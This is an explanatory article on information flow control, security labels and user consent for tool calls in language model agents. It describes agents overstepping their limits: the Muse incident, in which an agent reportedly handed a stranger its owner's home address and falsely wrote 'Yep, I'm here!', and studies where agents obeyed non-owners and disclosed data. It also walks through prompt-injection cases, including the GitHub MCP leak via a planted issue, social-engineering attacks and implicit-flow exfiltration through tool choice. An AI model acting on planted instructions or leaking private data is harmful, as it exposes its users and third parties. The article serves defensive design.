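# Information flow control and user consent for tool calls in language model agents

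## What can go wrong when an agent sends data through a tool?

A language model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it call tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, open a file, post a message or pay a bill. Anything the model writes into a tool call leaves the conversation, and some of it may be private. Information flow control is a method from computer security for deciding whether data may go to a given place. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything made from that data inherits the label. When the labels cannot settle a case, a person has to decide whether to consent. Both ideas are decades older than language models, but they have a new use in agents, because an agent reads from many places and writes to many others, along paths that no programmer has fixed in advance.

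### The agent loop

Suppose an employee asks an agent at work to tell the team when the new model comes out. The agent's program assembles a text for the language model out of the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool and the employee's request. The model cannot look anything up or send anything by itself; it only produces text. Its first output might be a request to search the employee's calendar. The program runs that search, adds the result to the text and gives the whole thing back to the model, which now has the date and writes a second request. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for developers, contains a call of this kind. Shortened, it looks like this:

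```
{
  "name": "SendMessageToChannel",
  "arguments": {
    "channelId": "launch-team",
    "content": "FYI, we will announce the new model this Friday"
  }
}
```

The model wrote everything under "arguments", both the message and the channel it goes to. The program passes the call to the chat service, which posts the message where everyone in the channel can see it. The program then adds the service's confirmation to the text, and the model either writes another call or answers the user. In many products, the agent reaches the chat service and the calendar through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools that other parties run.

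A model outputs a tool call as structured text, which ordinary code can read and hold back before the call runs. But the code cannot tell from the text alone where the data in it came from. If the call posts a sentence about Friday to a channel, an employee may have typed that sentence, or the model may have taken it from a planning document that half the channel has no right to see.

Security engineers call the places where data enters a system sources and the places where it can leave sinks. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something outside the agent. But a retrieval tool can also be a sink. A web search sends the query to the search company, so an agent that searches for a patient's name together with a diagnosis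 discloses both. For this reason, Microsoft suggests that a read-only tool that reaches the open internet should run only if all its arguments are public. The user's screen can be a sink too. If the chat window loads an image from a web address, the server at that address receives the request, along with any private text the model has included in it.

Everything the agent reads from its sources goes into the model's context, the text the model works from on each pass. After a morning's work, the context can hold the user's diary, a colleague's sales figures and a stranger's web page. Memory adds to this mix. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, inserts a stored profile of its user into the context on every turn (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026, *Agents of Chaos*) and keeps long-term memory files that the agent can search. Details that a user supplied for one task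 are therefore available during the next. Many of them will concern other people, the data subjects, who may not know that the agent exists.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by writing instructions into something the agent will read, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Kim and colleagues call the attack indirect when the attacker puts the text in a web page, document or email and never interacts with the agent directly. They consider indirect attacks highly realistic because the attacker needs only the ability to publish.

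The best-known example is a May 2025 demonstration by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, researchers at the security firm Invariant Labs, described in the firm's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). They set up an account on GitHub, the code-hosting service, with several private repositories (project folders of code) and a public one containing a small Pacman game. Anyone can open an "issue", a bug report or request, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one on the game. They worded it as a friendly suggestion. In the excerpt reproduced in the programmer Simon Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they called the project wonderful, wrote that its author deserved more recognition, and suggested reading the README file in each of the author's repositories and adding a chapter about the author.

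The account's owner then asked the agent, Claude Desktop running the very recently released Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. It listed the issues, read the planted one, opened the private repositories and wrote what it found into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public game. Anyone on the internet could then read the names of the owner's private projects, a plan to move to South America, and a salary.

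The Invariant Labs researchers attacked their own account, so nobody lost anything, and the firm sells tools against such attacks. Neither fact weakens the finding much. The firm stresses that GitHub's server code had no flaw and that every tool worked as intended. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but the firm says many users had already switched to "Always Allow". Willison calls the conditions for this attack a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them makes an agent fairly safe from this attack, but useful agents tend to have all three.

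The remedies differ in how much ordinary work they block. Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. This stops the leak but also prevents an owner from carrying a fix from one project to another. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This prevents a common kind of theft, but a scanner that searches for credentials would have caught little in the Pacman case, because a salary or a plan to emigrate does not look like an access token. Neither remedy tracks where the outgoing text came from.

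### Oversharing

Data can also leak without an attack. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarter's sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about sales but isn't allowed to see the figures yet. The agent has read both messages by the time it drafts a reply to Marco, and a helpful reply would contain the figures.

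Something close to this seems to have happened in September 2026 with Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched that month. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that within a day, a buyer was standing outside Robb's home late at night. By Robb's account, Muse had accepted the buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup and given out the address when the buyer asked for it. When the buyer arrived, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was not there and knew nothing of the arrangement. TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'*, which draws on Robb's posts, adds that the agreed price was low.

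Most of the evidence for the story is Robb's own account. Lellouche (2026) notes in *Muse, l'agent IA de Meta, est accusé d'avoir invité un inconnu* that a Meta manager cast doubt on it, while Sataua reports that the company contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, Michael and Roesner (2026) cite the incident as an example of the dangers agents pose.

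It can be reasonable to send the address, since a buyer who collects a keyboard needs to know where to go. If Robb is right, the agent's mistake was sending it to this person at this moment without telling the seller, and no list of forbidden data types would catch that. Michael and Roesner make the same point with passports. A rule that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines will fail a traveller who books through a specialist agency, as well as one who doesn't want the details sent to anyone.

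Muse had a safeguard for such moments, a second program called Sentinel that runs on the same machine but apart from the agent. According to Meta's description, as relayed by PPC Land, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and Sentinel asks the user when it judges that necessary. If both Meta's description and Robb's account are accurate, Sentinel let a home address through without asking. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) outlines a design in which sensitive actions need approval, while lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead. That design could explain why Sentinel didn't ask, since a reply to a buyer may well have looked like part of a task that Robb had authorised.

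### Persuasion

An agent that sells, negotiates or answers customers deals with people whose interests differ from its user's, and some of them will press for more than they should get. Their persuasion is harder to screen than a planted instruction. The agent only had to read the GitHub issue, but it has to answer a persuader's messages, so the program cannot simply strip them out. These messages also need not contain anything that resembles a command.

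*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) studied this with agents in three roles: a data subject who hands over information, a sender who holds it, and a recipient who tries to get it over several turns. The experimenters switched off the data subject after the handover, so nobody could grant consent and any disclosure counted as a leak. Recipients that ran on more capable models were better at persuading the sender over successive turns. A recipient running on a Gemini Flash model did poorly with its opening request but about as well as one running on GPT-4.1-mini in later turns, which suggests that a test of a single request will understate the risk. All the participants were programs, and the models they ran on are now old.

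*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) simulates a more elaborate form of persuasion, in which a language model impersonates someone the agent might trust. The attacker builds a relationship, introduces the topic, applies pressure and withdraws, with small talk in between. If the agent refuses an urgent plea, the attacker can switch to an emotional one. In some runs, the attacker also inserts a direct order to ignore the safety rules, so a single attack can combine persuasion and injection.

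There is less evidence from live systems. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks probing agents that had email accounts, a chat server and full use of a computer. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and were vulnerable to impersonation. Some attempts failed, including one in which an agent rejected the manipulation. The study's eleven case studies were hand-picked, so they cannot give a failure rate. The agents also had no restrictions on their tools, so the findings describe systems in which nothing checks a message before the model sends it.

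Outside the laboratory, hackers say they took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the email address on file, according to a 404 Media report cited in Techdirt's *Whoops* (2026). This would be account theft rather than a data leak, but the weakness is related because the chatbot had the power to change an account and used it for someone who had no right to request the change.

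### Why access control is not enough

The usual protection for private data is access control, a set of rules about which people or programs may open or change which files. In the GitHub attack, those rules worked. The owner could read the private repositories and write to the public one, the agent acted with the owner's rights, and each call was legitimate on its own. The harm came from moving data from the private repositories to the public one. Narrower rights help, but they make the agent correspondingly less useful, since it cannot work on private repositories it cannot open. A user also cannot easily undo a grant of access. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that this cannot be undone.

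In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula studied this problem for the US Air Force at the MITRE Corporation. They considered a user with a high clearance who runs a program that someone else has tampered with. Because the program has the user's rights, it can read a secret file and copy it into an unclassified one without breaking any rule about who may read what. Their model forbids anyone from reading above their clearance, and it also forbids a program with access to secret material from writing to a less secret place. An agent that follows a planted instruction is in roughly the same position as the tampered program. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, soon reversed the idea to protect trustworthy data from contamination by untrustworthy data.

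Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* generalised the scheme from military ranks to any suitable set of labels with a rule for combining them, and tracked how information moves between variables in a program. Surveys of agents still build on it. For example, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the fifteen works its search started from.

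The idea reached consumer devices in 2010 with TaintDroid, a modified version of Android by William Enck and colleagues. At the time, Android users approved an app's permissions when they installed it. They could see that an app requested location and internet access, but not whether it sent their location over the internet. TaintDroid marked data from sensors such as the GPS receiver as it entered an app, carried the mark through variables, files and messages between apps, and recorded when marked data left the phone. In a test of 30 popular apps, it found 68 cases of possible misuse across 20 apps, and 15 apps sent the user's location to advertisers' servers.

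TaintDroid used taint tracking, which marks data at its source and passes the mark on to anything derived from it. Information flow control also uses the marks to decide where data may go. For agents, the two labels that matter are a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data, and an integrity label, which records whether an outsider could have written it. With both labels, the program can stop an agent from posting publicly after it has read both a stranger's issue and a private repository, but allow the post if it has read only one of them. Similarly, only Alex was entitled to read both Priya's message and Marco's, so a reply that draws on both may not be sent to Marco automatically.

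TaintDroid could track data more easily than a system for agents can, because a phone processor executes one small instruction at a time, each with known inputs and a known output. A language model draws on its entire context for every word it writes, and no one can tell from a finished sentence which document it came from.

### Allow, deny or ask

Labels would have marked Robb's address as being for Robb alone, but they could not have settled whether to share it. Blocking it for good would have ended the sale, and only Robb could decide whether this buyer should have it. A consent gate holds a tool call for such a decision until a person approves it. Commercial agents already have simple versions. Claude, for instance, offers three settings for each permission, which Michael and Roesner give as "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Consent gates have limits that labels cannot fix.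 Too many questions lead people to approve by reflex, a danger that Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios when they launched Muse. The person asked may also be the wrong one. For example, Alex can approve the reply to Marco, but the sales figures came from Priya.

A system that checks a tool call before it runs can therefore allow it, deny it, or ask the user. Microsoft publishes a sample policy for the tool in the example above, which posts to a channel. The policy allows the message if the agent has read nothing untrusted, or if everyone in the channel is already allowed to read the content. Otherwise, the system asks the user and identifies the people who would gain access to the content. The first condition is debatable, because it guards against planted instructions but does little about the agent's own mistakes. The policy denies by default, which agrees with Jerome Saltzer and Michael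 Schroeder's 1975 principle that a system should refuse anything no rule permits.

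## How do labels decide whether a tool call may run?

To apply Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages, a program must determine whether the agent has read anything untrusted and who may read the message it is about to send. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) present a formal model for determining both. Several later systems build on its definitions. The model needs labels that a program can compare and combine, and an agent loop that carries them from each tool result to the next tool call. A policy is then a short condition on labels, which ordinary code can check without calling a language model.

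### Comparing and combining labels

The simplest confidentiality labels are "public" and "secret". Public data may go into a secret file, but secret data may not go onto a public page. Security researchers write this as public ⊑ secret, where ⊑ means "may flow to". This relation is a partial order, which means that every label may flow to itself, that permissions chain (if a ⊑ b and b ⊑ c, then a ⊑ c), and that no two different labels may flow to each other, though some pairs allow no flow in either direction.

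Data made from several pieces needs a label at least as strict as the label on each piece. The join of two labels, written a ⊔ b, is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both, so public ⊔ secret = secret. For this purpose, a lattice is a set of labels ordered by strictness in which every pair has a join. The textbook definition, as in Ethan Cecchetti's 2024 lecture notes on information flow control, also requires every pair to have a "meet", the strictest label that may flow to both, but Costa and colleagues never need one.

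"Secret" is too coarse for an office, where each person may read different things. A richer confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, while B, C and D may read another. A summary of the two could reveal something from either, so its readers must have the right to read both:

```
{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}
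```

The intersection follows from the definition of a join. A shorter list of readers is a stricter label, so S ⊑ R means that everyone in R is also in S. A safe label for the summary must be a subset of both lists. The empty set is also safe, but then nobody could read the summary. The intersection is the largest subset of both lists, so it is the least strict safe label.

For integrity, the simplest labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", with trusted ⊑ untrusted. Trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data may not go where the system relies on trusted data. The fuller version lists everyone who could have written the data. If A, B and C could have written one document and B, C and D the other, any of the four could have influenced the summary:

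```
{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}
```

Here a longer list is stricter because it includes more possible attackers, and the union is the shortest list that covers both documents. The choice between intersection and union depends on what the list means. Cecchetti gives a confidentiality label that lists the permissions a reader must hold. The join of two such labels is also a union, because a reader of the summary needs every permission on both lists.

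An agent needs both kinds of label, so each piece of data carries a pair, and the program joins the two halves separately. Each half has two possible values, which gives four labels. Data labelled (trusted, public) may flow anywhere, and (untrusted, secret) is the strictest label. The other two, (trusted, secret) and (untrusted, public), are in between, and data with either label may not flow to the other. Their join is (untrusted, secret), so an agent can reach the strictest label by reading two pieces of data that don't have that label themselves.

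### The labelled agent loop

Costa and colleagues divide the agent's program in two. A planner keeps the conversation and picks the next action, which is to query the model, call a tool or answer the user. A loop around it carries out that action. Tools read from and write to a datastore, which stands for mailboxes, files and everything else outside the conversation, and the items in it have labels of their own. One round of the labelled version goes like this:

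1. A message arrives with a label. By default, the developer's instructions and the user's request are (trusted, public). A tool result brings the label it received in step 5 of the previous round.
2. The planner appends the message to the conversation and joins its label into the context label, the combined label of everything the model has read so far.
3. The loop sends the conversation to the model and puts the whole context label on whatever the model writes back, since nobody can tell which parts of the conversation the model used.
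4. If the model has asked for a tool, the call itself and each of its arguments carry that label. The policy engine, which is ordinary code outside the model, compares them with the policy for the tool. The tool runs only if they pass.
5. The loop labels the tool's result, which becomes the next message.

The label in step 5 is a join over everything that could have shaped the result:

```
label(result) = label(call) ⊔ labels(arguments) ⊔ labels(data the tool may read)
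```

Anything the tool may have written to the datastore gets the same label. Otherwise an agent could save a secret in a notes file and read it back with a clean label. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a command line for agents, stores the labels with the files so that the labels persist when the agent starts a new conversation.

The GitHub attack shows how this loop works. Microsoft labels content from public repositories (untrusted, public) and content from private ones (trusted, private). The context starts at (trusted, public) with the owner's request and becomes (untrusted, public) when the list of issues is added. The model then follows the instructions in the planted issue and reads the private repositories. The program allows this because reading them reveals nothing to outsiders, and the context becomes (untrusted, private). The model's call to open a pull request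 on the public game repository carries that label, so the policy engine blocks it whether or not the model has detected the attack.

In the formal loop, a failed check ends the run. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues instead had the program notify the model that a policy had blocked the call, so the model could look for another way to finish the task. Other systems let the user decide whether to allow the call.

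A join can only make the context label stricter, so one stranger's web page leaves the context untrusted for the rest of the session. The program also labels output by what the agent has read, regardless of what the output says. After the agent has read a private file, a reply that only says "Thanks, I'll look at this on Monday" gets the same label as one that quotes the file. This causes label creep, in which strict labels spread until they block harmless calls. One remedy is to keep some tool results out of the conversation, in variables that the model can refer to but not read. Arguments can then have labels that differ from the context label.

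### Two basic policies

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call the two basic policies "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Trusted action allows a consequential call only if the model made the decision in a trusted context. Permitted flow allows a call to send data only if every recipient, such as an addressee of an email or a member of a group chat, is one of the data's permitted readers.

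For each tool, both policies set a limit, which is the strictest label that the call and each argument may carry, and the engine checks that the actual label may flow to that limit. Trusted action sets the limit at (trusted, any readers), and permitted flow sets it at (any integrity, R) for the data being sent. The 2025 paper requires every argument of a consequential call to be trusted, while Kolluri and colleagues require this only for the arguments that matter, such as the recipient of a payment. This difference has no effect in the plain loop, because all the arguments carry the context label.

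Whoever writes the policies decides which calls count as consequential. The formal model treats answers to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. This is unsafe in a chat window that loads images from the web, because an answer can then leak data. For such cases, Costa and colleagues suggest checking every action the planner proposes, including its final answer.

Permitted flow alone does not stop prompt injection, but it limits the damage because no data reaches anyone its label excludes. A planted instruction could still make the agent delete a calendar or post nonsense in a public channel. Trusted action alone keeps strangers from steering the agent but does not limit who receives the data. An agent that has read only trusted internal documents could email all of them to the wrong person.

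For a tool that sends data, a designer can demand both policies or accept either. Suppose the agent wants to post a message in public:

| What the agent has read | Trusted action alone | Permitted flow alone | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | runs | runs | runs | runs |
| Trusted and private | runs | stops | stops | runs |
| Untrusted and public | stops | runs | stops | runs |
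| Untrusted and private | stops | stops | stops | stops |

When a tool must meet both policies, a message goes out only if no outsider could have influenced it and no unauthorised person will receive it. This is the most restrictive choice, and it would stop an agent from reading a public web page and posting a summary of it in a public channel, although that harms nobody's privacy. The "either" column blocks a message only if an outsider could have influenced it and an unauthorised person would receive it, as in the GitHub attack. Kolluri and colleagues use this rule for all tools that send data, and apply trusted action to other consequential tools. It would also have stopped Muse from automatically sending out Matt Robb's address, provided the program had labelled the buyer's messages untrusted and the address private.

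Kolluri and colleagues hold that these two policies are enough for most practical situations. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and Trampert, 2026) also applies the same kind of check to an agent that operates a web browser. There, the check covers typing, clicking and opening pages instead of tool calls, and the labels are on the individual elements of each page.

### Declassification and endorsement

In the second row of the table, two of the columns allow private data to reach people its label excludes. Deliberately releasing data this way is called declassification. Useful systems need it, for example to give Robb's address to a genuine buyer, but an attacker might trigger the release.

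Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, describe a property that addresses this danger. Declassification is robust if attackers can affect neither whether information gets out nor which information it is. Their example is a one-line program in which z is secret and y is public:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change x controls whether a secret is released, and one who can change z, perhaps by getting another secret copied into it, controls which secret is released. The release is robust only if the attacker can change neither variable. In an agent, x corresponds to the model's decision to make the call and z to the message it sends. Someone who attacks a robust system learns no more than someone who only watches it, so a designer only needs to check that the system releases the right things when nobody is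 attacking it.

Trusted action gives agents a form of this property, because an agent with a trusted context has read nothing that an outsider could have written. The property also holds in the "either" column, where a forbidden flow can happen only in a trusted context. Such a release may still be unintentional, because language models misread their users and make unnecessary calls even when all the data is trusted. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this in their threat model, but they also say that one can assume the release is intentional, which is too strong. Myers and colleagues claimed less for robustness and did not intend it as a complete answer to whether a release is secure.

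Kim, Trampert and colleagues let the designer remove the exception for trusted contexts, which means moving from "either" to "permitted flow alone" in the table. The engine then also catches leaks caused by the model's own mistakes, but the user may have to answer more requests about harmless calls, and an unsupervised agent may finish fewer tasks.

Endorsement is the counterpart for integrity, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Myers and colleagues added it to their scheme because full robustness rules out many systems that are secure enough in practice. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks, each of which needs a consequential tool call. A user can approve the ten calls one by one, or endorse the email once and let the agent carry out all ten tasks. But an endorsement covers the whole email, so if a stranger had added an eleventh task,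 the agent would treat that as trusted too.

Their agent offers no matching way to declassify a document permanently. They argue that whether it is right to share something private depends heavily on the situation, so the user should judge each call. When a user approves a message, the approval declassifies the private data for that message only. The data keeps its label, so the agent asks the user again the next time the data would go to an unauthorised recipient.

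### Alex, Priya and Marco

The example that Microsoft uses to explain oversharing comes down to a few set operations. Alex's agent reads Priya's preview of the quarterly sales, which Alex and Priya may read, and Marco's question, which Alex and Marco may read. It then drafts an answer to Marco:

```
Readers of Priya's email:    {Alex, Priya}
Readers of Marco's email:    {Alex, Marco}
Readers of the reply:        {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
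Recipients of the reply:     {Marco}
```

Marco is not in {Alex}, so permitted flow stops the reply. It would also stop a reply that left out the figures, because the label depends on what the agent has read. The order of work matters for the same reason. If the agent had answered Marco before opening Priya's email, the context label would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could have gone out automatically.

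Now suppose Priya had copied Marco in. Her email would have the readers {Alex, Priya, Marco}, and the result changes:

```
Readers of the reply:        {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}
Recipients of the reply:     {Marco}
```

Marco was already allowed to read Priya's email, so the agent may send the reply without asking. But Priya is no longer a permitted reader, because Marco wrote only to Alex. If the agent tried to copy her in on the reply, permitted flow would block it, even though the figures came from her.

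These results depend on how accurate the lists of readers are. Costa and colleagues count an email's sender and recipients as its readers, but acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. The check would stop the reply even if Priya had already told Marco the figures in person.

Integrity labels also matter here, because a company might reasonably treat email between colleagues as trusted. The context label would then be (trusted, {Alex}). A policy that allows a call when either the context is trusted or the flow is permitted, like Microsoft's sample for chat messages, would let the agent send Marco the sales figures. The policy treats the release as a legitimate declassification because no outsider has interfered. To catch this leak, the policy must require permitted flow even in trusted contexts, or colleagues' emails must count as untrusted. The extra questions to the user are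 worthwhile for an agent that handles other people's information.

### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

The strictest guarantee a system could offer is noninterference, which means that secret inputs have no influence on public outputs. If two runs have the same public inputs but different secrets, their public outputs must be the same. A single run therefore cannot show whether a program meets this standard. Cecchetti gives the example of two programs that both print 6 when the secret input is 3. One doubles its input, and the other always prints 6. An observer can tell them apart only by running them again with a different secret.

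The labelled loop offers something weaker, which Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, devised to pin down what taint trackers such as TaintDroid actually enforce. Explicit secrecy keeps the sequence of actions fixed. Take one run of the agent and write down the tool calls it made. Then replay exactly those calls on a second datastore that differs from the first only in its secrets. If the public parts come out the same for every such datastore, the run has passed. In symbols, let g be the combined effect of the calls, and let d₁ =ₚ d₂ mean that two datastores agree on everything public. The requirement is:

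```
if d₁ =ₚ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₚ g(d₂)
```

An agent that uses a tool to copy a private salary file onto a public web page fails this test, because a replay with a different salary puts a different number on the page. This is an explicit flow, in which the secret itself is copied to a public place.

The definition depends on where one draws the line between data and control. Schoepe and colleagues leave that choice to whoever applies the definition, and suggest counting as data every part of the system that directly contains secrets. Costa and colleagues count only the datastore as data and treat the conversation as control. Read literally, their version misses a secret that the model copies from a tool result into an argument, because the replay repeats the same argument whatever the second datastore contains. The label check is stricter than the stated theorem on this point. It catches this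 case, which is the one that matters most for agents, because the argument carries the context label.

The proof of the guarantee also treats the language model as deterministic and excludes side channels such as timing and the length of network packets. It assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it does not cover a malicious tool that hides instructions in its own description.

### Leaking through the choice of tool

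The main thing explicit secrecy leaves out is the implicit flow, in which a secret affects what a program does next and an observer works backwards from the action. Schoepe and colleagues illustrate it with a program in which h is secret and l is public:

```
if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2
output l
```

Each branch of the program outputs a constant, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy, which only rules out copying h to the output. It fails noninterference because anyone who sees the output learns whether h is zero. The reverse can also happen. A program that outputs h when h is zero, and 0 otherwise, satisfies noninterference because it always prints 0, but it fails explicit secrecy because one of its branches outputs h.

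An agent can leak information in the same way through its choice of tool. Suppose Alex asks for help preparing for tomorrow, and the agent reads Alex's private diary. The agent calls a tool that loads the hospital's parking page if the diary shows a hospital appointment, and otherwise calls one that loads the menu of a café near the office. Neither tool takes any arguments, so there are none for permitted flow to check against a list of readers. Trusted action also allows either call, because the diary is trusted. Someone who can see which page the agent loaded still learns whether Alex is going to hospital, which is one bit of information.

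Costa and colleagues accept this leak because they consider noninterference too restrictive for an agent. Under noninterference, an agent that had used any tool that may read secrets could essentially no longer use any tool that may write somewhere public. Once Alex's agent had read the diary, for example, it could not load web pages. They note that TaintDroid and web browsers made the same compromise, and judge that explicit secrecy, together with rules about the sequence of calls, stops most practical prompt injection attacks. In the plain loop, the compromise gives the agent less extra freedom than this suggests, because every argument carries the context label and permitted flow already blocks most public messages after a private read. The compromise helps more once an agent keeps private data in variables.

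The comparison with TaintDroid is only partly reassuring, because Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially risky with malicious code, where the attacker picks which flows to exploit. An agent that follows planted instructions is much like malicious code in this respect. An attacker who could make it repeat a two-way choice a hundred times could extract a random password of twenty lower-case letters. Trusted action prevents this for the calls it covers, but if a designer exempts web lookups as harmless, an attacker can still use them to leak data this way.

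In *We are Family*, Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld describe a range of methods between tracking data alone and tracking every effect of a secret on a program's control flow. Kim, Trampert and colleagues make the network check stricter by treating every web request, even one that only loads a page, as a way of sending data. Their system compares the destination with the label of everything the agent has read so far, whatever the request contains. They cite an incident in which OpenAI agents with permission only to read the web wrote to a public wiki. The exception for trusted contexts would still allow the page loads in the diary example. But if the agent had also read a stranger's text, the system would block both loads, so a planted instruction could not use them to leak a secret.

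*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, an auditing tool that searches a completed agent run for places where untrusted text influenced the choice of a later action. The audit may find an implicit flow that the labels missed, but only after the tool call has run.

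## How can labels be tracked through a language model?

The labelled loop puts the label of the whole context on everything the model writes. A language model computes each token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it, so any of them could have affected it. Costa and colleagues call this rule sound but concede that it may be too conservative. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats label tracking through models as an open problem, and the combined label of all the inputs as the only safe assumption for now. Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, still labels model output this way.

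### Label creep

The rule can become a nuisance within minutes. Suppose Alex gives an agent five small errands:

| Errand | Label on the call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web for the library's opening hours | (trusted, public) | runs |
| Open Alex's payslip and report the net pay | (untrusted, public) | runs |
| Search the web for tomorrow's weather | (untrusted, {Alex}) | blocked |
| Look up trains to the airport | (untrusted, {Alex}) | blocked |
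| Post "Lunch is at noon" in a public channel | (untrusted, {Alex}) | blocked |

Once the agent has read the library's web page and the payslip, even the looser rule, which accepts either a trusted context or a permitted flow, blocks every call that would reach anyone but Alex. This includes the weather search, which has nothing to do with Alex's pay, because its label would be the same if the web page had told the agent to put the salary into the query. Alex could have avoided the problem by asking about the payslip last, or by starting a new conversation, in which the agent would no longer remember the morning's work.

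For a single model call, the cautious rule is usually right. In *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) examined 9,083 cases in which a Python program inserts a value into a prompt, such as a user's question or a retrieved document. About 15% of the values had no visible effect on the model's output. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a share of 12–14% in a second collection of open-source projects. The share is probably higher in an agent's context, because an agent keeps whatever it read for earlier tasks, whereas a programmer puts a value into a prompt because the call needs it. One unneeded document is enough to make the label stricter.

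### Answering again from fewer documents

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, keep only the labels of documents that the answer needs. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers as usual from all the documents.
2. The program picks a less strict label, such as "trusted", and sets aside every document that may not flow to it.
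3. The program measures how likely the model would have been to write the same answer from the remaining documents. If the answer is almost as likely as before, the program accepts the label and looks for one that is less strict still.
4. The model writes a new answer from the remaining documents only. The program returns this answer with the new label and discards the first one.

Step 3 uses perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a model finds a text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gives to the n tokens of the original answer, the test is:

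```
perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

accept the label if
perplexity(fewer documents) − perplexity(all documents) ≤ λ
```

The designer chooses the tolerance λ. In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City, and a web search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one that gives about 8 million. The model answers 8.4 million. It would have written nearly the same sentence from the trusted page alone, so the answer can carry the label "trusted".

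The number of extra model calls depends on the number of labels. With two labels, the method needs one check and, if the check succeeds, one new answer. With the four combinations of trusted or untrusted and public or secret, it needs at most three checks. A check takes less computation than an answer because the model only scores text that already exists. Labels that are lists of readers can require many more checks. If 14 documents each have their own label, there are 16,384 possible combinations. The search usually skips most of them, but in the worst case the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of documents.

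Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models, which are now old. On 64 questions about invented people's personal details, each with 14 documents, it found exactly the right sets of documents 86% of the time. Asking the model which documents it had used worked at most 13% of the time. The method did worse on questions about news articles. Of 3,465 questions, 647 could be answered without the untrusted article, and the method identified 57% of these with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. The paper's headline figure of more than 85% comes from 40 handwritten agent conversations, of which only 20 had a label that could be relaxed. The method relaxed 17 of those 20 labels with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. The results depend heavily on λ, and the best value differed between the datasets.

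The method's main strength is that it doesn't leak text when the estimate is wrong. In the news test with the smaller model, 23% of the relaxed labels left out an article that the original answer had needed. The model wrote the new answer without seeing that article, so the user got a worse answer but no text leaked. The method prevents leaks even if one of the documents contains a prompt injection, provided the documents started with the right labels.

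The guarantee covers the words of the answer, but the decision to relax the label still depends on the private documents. Suppose an agent uses a public and a private calendar to draft a public note about when Alex is free. The note goes out only if the private calendar doesn't change the answer; otherwise the label stays private. Someone watching the channel could therefore learn whether the private calendar contained anything relevant. This is an implicit flow of about one bit per answer, similar to the leak through the choice of tool. Costa and colleagues write that their framework could accommodate the method, but they left it out for simplicity.

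### Measuring influence inside the model

Writing every answer twice would be unnecessary if the model's own computation showed which inputs mattered. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, try to measure this at Columbia University with a method they call Geometric Information Flow. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The method considers small random changes to the embeddings of one span of the input and estimates how far they shift the probabilities of the next token. Formally, it estimates mutual information, which here means how much someone who saw the next token could learn about the change. The score comes from a matrix M:

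```
M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J
score = ½ log det(I + τM) ≈ (τ/2) × trace(M)
```

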